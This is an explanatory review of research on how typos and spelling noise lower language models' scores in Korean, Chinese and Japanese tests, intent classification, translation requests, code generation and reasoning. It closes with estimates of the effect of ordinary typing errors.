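Training on a language doesn't necessarily protect a model from typos in it. Lee and Lee added typos to Korean exam questions, but not to the answer choices, and tested four models of up to about eight billion parameters. The noise was heavy when 25 per cent of syllables had errors, since a three-syllable word then had a 58 per cent chance of at least one error. At that rate, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, which LG built for Korean and English, lost up to 10.0 points, while Qwen3-4B, a general multilingual model, lost up to 7.0.

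Removing even a quarter of the spaces from Korean text had almost no effect on scores. Missing spaces are also the most common Korean typing error, so ordinary typing errors in Korean should lower scores less than the largest losses suggest. In Japanese, the wrong-key errors that Mibayashi and Ohshima simulated lowered scores by five to seven points on average.

The largest loss for a non-English language was in Chinese, where Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94 to 64 per cent on 100 elementary mathematics problems in Zhu and colleagues' study. But the study's "keyboard" noise replaced each chosen character with one that has a nearby number in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters. People who type Chinese through pinyin would rarely make such an error, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary typing errors affect the model.

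### Short requests to an assistant

A voice assistant or customer-service program often has to sort a short message into one of many categories, such as a question about the weather or a request for music. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested 41 open models on 500 such messages from the MASSIVE collection. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8 per cent, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

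The ratio could be large simply because Qwen2.5 lost very little accuracy, and the test used only one random placement of the typos. The finding that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness is more useful, because it means a developer choosing between models has to test them on misspelled messages as well.

In the same test, changing all the text to lower case changed every competitive model's score by 0.0 points. This isn't evidence of robustness because, as Brom and Weigang point out, MASSIVE is already in lower case.

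Brom and Weigang tested Jev 1.13, a model designed for this kind of choice, on MASSIVE. Typos in 10 per cent of words, or a mixture of errors at rates of up to 20 per cent, lowered its score by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Removing the accents from Portuguese messages made no detectable difference.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter when a program acts only on answers in which the model is confident. Brom and Weigang chose confidence thresholds so that at least 95 per cent of the accepted answers would be correct. The thresholds met this target on clean messages for every system, but accuracy fell below it on noisy ones. A developer who wants such a guarantee should set the threshold using messages with realistic errors.

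### Misspelled instructions and code

The six models that Schmidtová and colleagues tested with misspelled translation requests included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each translated 500 passages per language pair. To compare different kinds of error, they measured how closely translation quality followed the similarity between the altered request and the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as the request moved further from the original, and 0 would mean no such relationship:

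| Change to the request | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random letter substitutions | 0.77 |
| Misspellings based on sound | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Realistic spelling errors | 0.49 |
| Learners' phrasing with spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing | 0.18 |

Spelling errors generally did more harm than unusual phrasing. Combining the two to imitate people with limited English gave about the same correlation as spelling errors alone, so the phrasing seems to have added little.

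These correlations measure how consistently quality fell, not how far it fell. They varied with the original request. For one short request, the correlation for realistic spelling errors was −0.01, probably because the request contained few words that a typo could damage. Another request worked better with learners' phrasing.

Misspelled translation requests mostly made models ignore the requested format, but when GPT-4o-mini's score fell, the translation itself was more likely to be worse. The automatic metric, COMET, also missed some serious failures, since it can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian.

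Language models can write faulty code when they follow a prompt's text too literally. Romanou and colleagues added typos, extra spaces, split words and similar noise to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.20 to 0.92 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 47.56 to 1.83 per cent. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which Python can't run.

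The noise in this test damaged names that the program had to use, so a model that copied the prompt accurately wrote a broken program. Misspellings in a plain English request would probably have a much smaller effect.

### Reasoning and correction

More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from typos. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard substitutions lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the difference amounts to 22 answers out of 400, and 17 of those are on HellaSwag. On PIQA, the model lost fewer points with reasoning than without.

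Romanou and colleagues found that telling Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning helped slightly. Typos, missing words and extra spaces together lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.38 points with written reasoning and 2.79 points without it. Neither study showed that reasoning is enough to overcome the effect of misspelled text.

Claude's accuracy on clean text without written reasoning was 92.00 per cent in this analysis, compared with 78.64 per cent in the main test. The analysis left out questions where a program couldn't find the model's answer, and it seems to have given large benchmarks more weight. Some of the errors in the main test may therefore be answers in the wrong format.

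Asking a small model to correct the text before answering can lower its accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected GSM8K problems with keyboard typos before solving them, it regained half of the accuracy it had lost. But doing the same with BoolQ passages cut its accuracy from 73 to 13 per cent, because it rewrote details that the questions depended on. A "noise-aware" prompt lowered accuracy on both benchmarks with both kinds of typo. A 70-billion-parameter model was a better corrector, but its corrections helped only with keyboard typos in BoolQ.

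Lee and Lee tried a more selective approach in Korean. They trained a simple classifier to detect typos from a model's internal state, and let the model reason at length only when the classifier found some. This kept much of the accuracy gained from longer reasoning without using it on every question. For a random pair of questions, one clean and one with typos, the classifier gave the question with typos the higher score 91 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

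### Why the results seem to conflict

Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of these studies, so its results show how much the method matters:

| Study | Questions | Share of words with typos | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *At the Edge of Understanding* | General knowledge | 5% | 66.7 | 51.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | BoolQ | 10% | 83.4 | 72.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GSM8K | 10% | 69.8 | 51.8 |
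| Romanou and colleagues | Six benchmarks | About 50% (setting) | 43.5 | 34.2 |

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in one word out of 20 lowered the model's score by almost 16 points. In Romanou and colleagues' *Brittlebench*, a noise setting ten times as high lowered it by only nine. One reason is that the model's score was already much closer to chance in *Brittlebench*. If guessing gives about 25 per cent in both tests, the model lost 38 per cent of its score above chance in *At the Edge of Understanding* and 50 per cent in *Brittlebench*. By this measure, the loss was larger with more noise, as expected, but the difference is still small for such different amounts of noise.

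The way a tester asks the question and extracts the answer can affect a model's score more than typos do. Llama 3.3 70B solved 54 per cent of clean GSM8K problems in tests by Romanou and colleagues, and 92 to 95 per cent in tests by Zhu and colleagues. A model of that size can do the arithmetic, so many of its failures in the first tests probably came from the format of the prompt or the answer.

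The studies also put typos in different parts of the prompt. Lee and Lee left the answer choices clean, while Zhao and colleagues misspelled them along with the questions. Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as changes to the prompt, which could include the choices and the instructions. If so, the losses they report include both misread questions and answers given in the wrong form. That might help explain why a strong model's score fell so much on easy yes/no questions.

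Large language models are far more robust to spelling noise than older translation systems, mostly when the noise is heavy, but typos can still lower their scores. The consistent losses come mainly from small models and from mathematics problems where one damaged word or number can change the answer. These tests don't show steady progress among the large models, since GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-4o.

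### What to expect from ordinary typos

People make far fewer typos than most of these tests contain. To estimate the effect of a realistic number, it helps to know how losses grow with the noise rate. Averaging Zhu and colleagues' results for the four small models over all four benchmarks gives:

| Share of words with a typo | Points lost to keyboard substitutions | Points lost to swaps |
|---|---|---|
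| 5% | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 13.0 | 15.6 |
| 20% | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 35.4 | 35.6 |

The losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of typos, though each typo does slightly more harm at low rates. MTNT's Reddit comments contain about 2.2 errors per 100 words. Scaling GPT-5.4's losses down to that rate gives one to two extra wrong answers per 100 questions with reasoning off, and two to three with high reasoning effort. Scaling down the small models' losses at the 5 per cent rate gives three to four extra wrong answers per 100.

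These rough estimates assume that GPT-5.4's losses shrink with the noise rate as the small models' losses do, and GPT-5.4's results come from only 400 questions. The estimates also include losses from typos in numbers. A chatbot can ask what the user meant, but a benchmark counts that reply as a wrong answer.

In most messages, a typo will probably not change the answer. Numbers, names, units and words such as "not" are still worth checking before sending a question. Correcting other typos is unlikely to help much, since even the small models lost little or nothing when the typos were in irrelevant text.

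*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes an earlier finding that PhenoBCBERT, a model that identifies symptoms and other traits in medical text, remained accurate when random letters in the terms changed. But recognising a misspelled symptom is only part of giving safe medical advice. Accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure whether typos change the advice, so a tester would have to send the same patient's message with and without typos and check whether the model recommends the same treatment, dose and urgency.

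*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that AI systems will do much worse on questions from people who represent themselves than on questions from lawyers, but says researchers still need to measure the gap. It cites performance drops of roughly 20 to 33 per cent from PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark. Those drops came from adversarial prompts, so they are a poor guide to the effect of accidental typos. People without a lawyer are also likely to leave out relevant facts, which could matter far more than spelling.

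Zhu and colleagues note that their benchmarks contain only single questions of ordinary length, not long documents or multi-step AI agent tasks. An agent given a misspelled file name might recover by searching for the right file, or it might find a different file that has the misspelled name and change that one instead.
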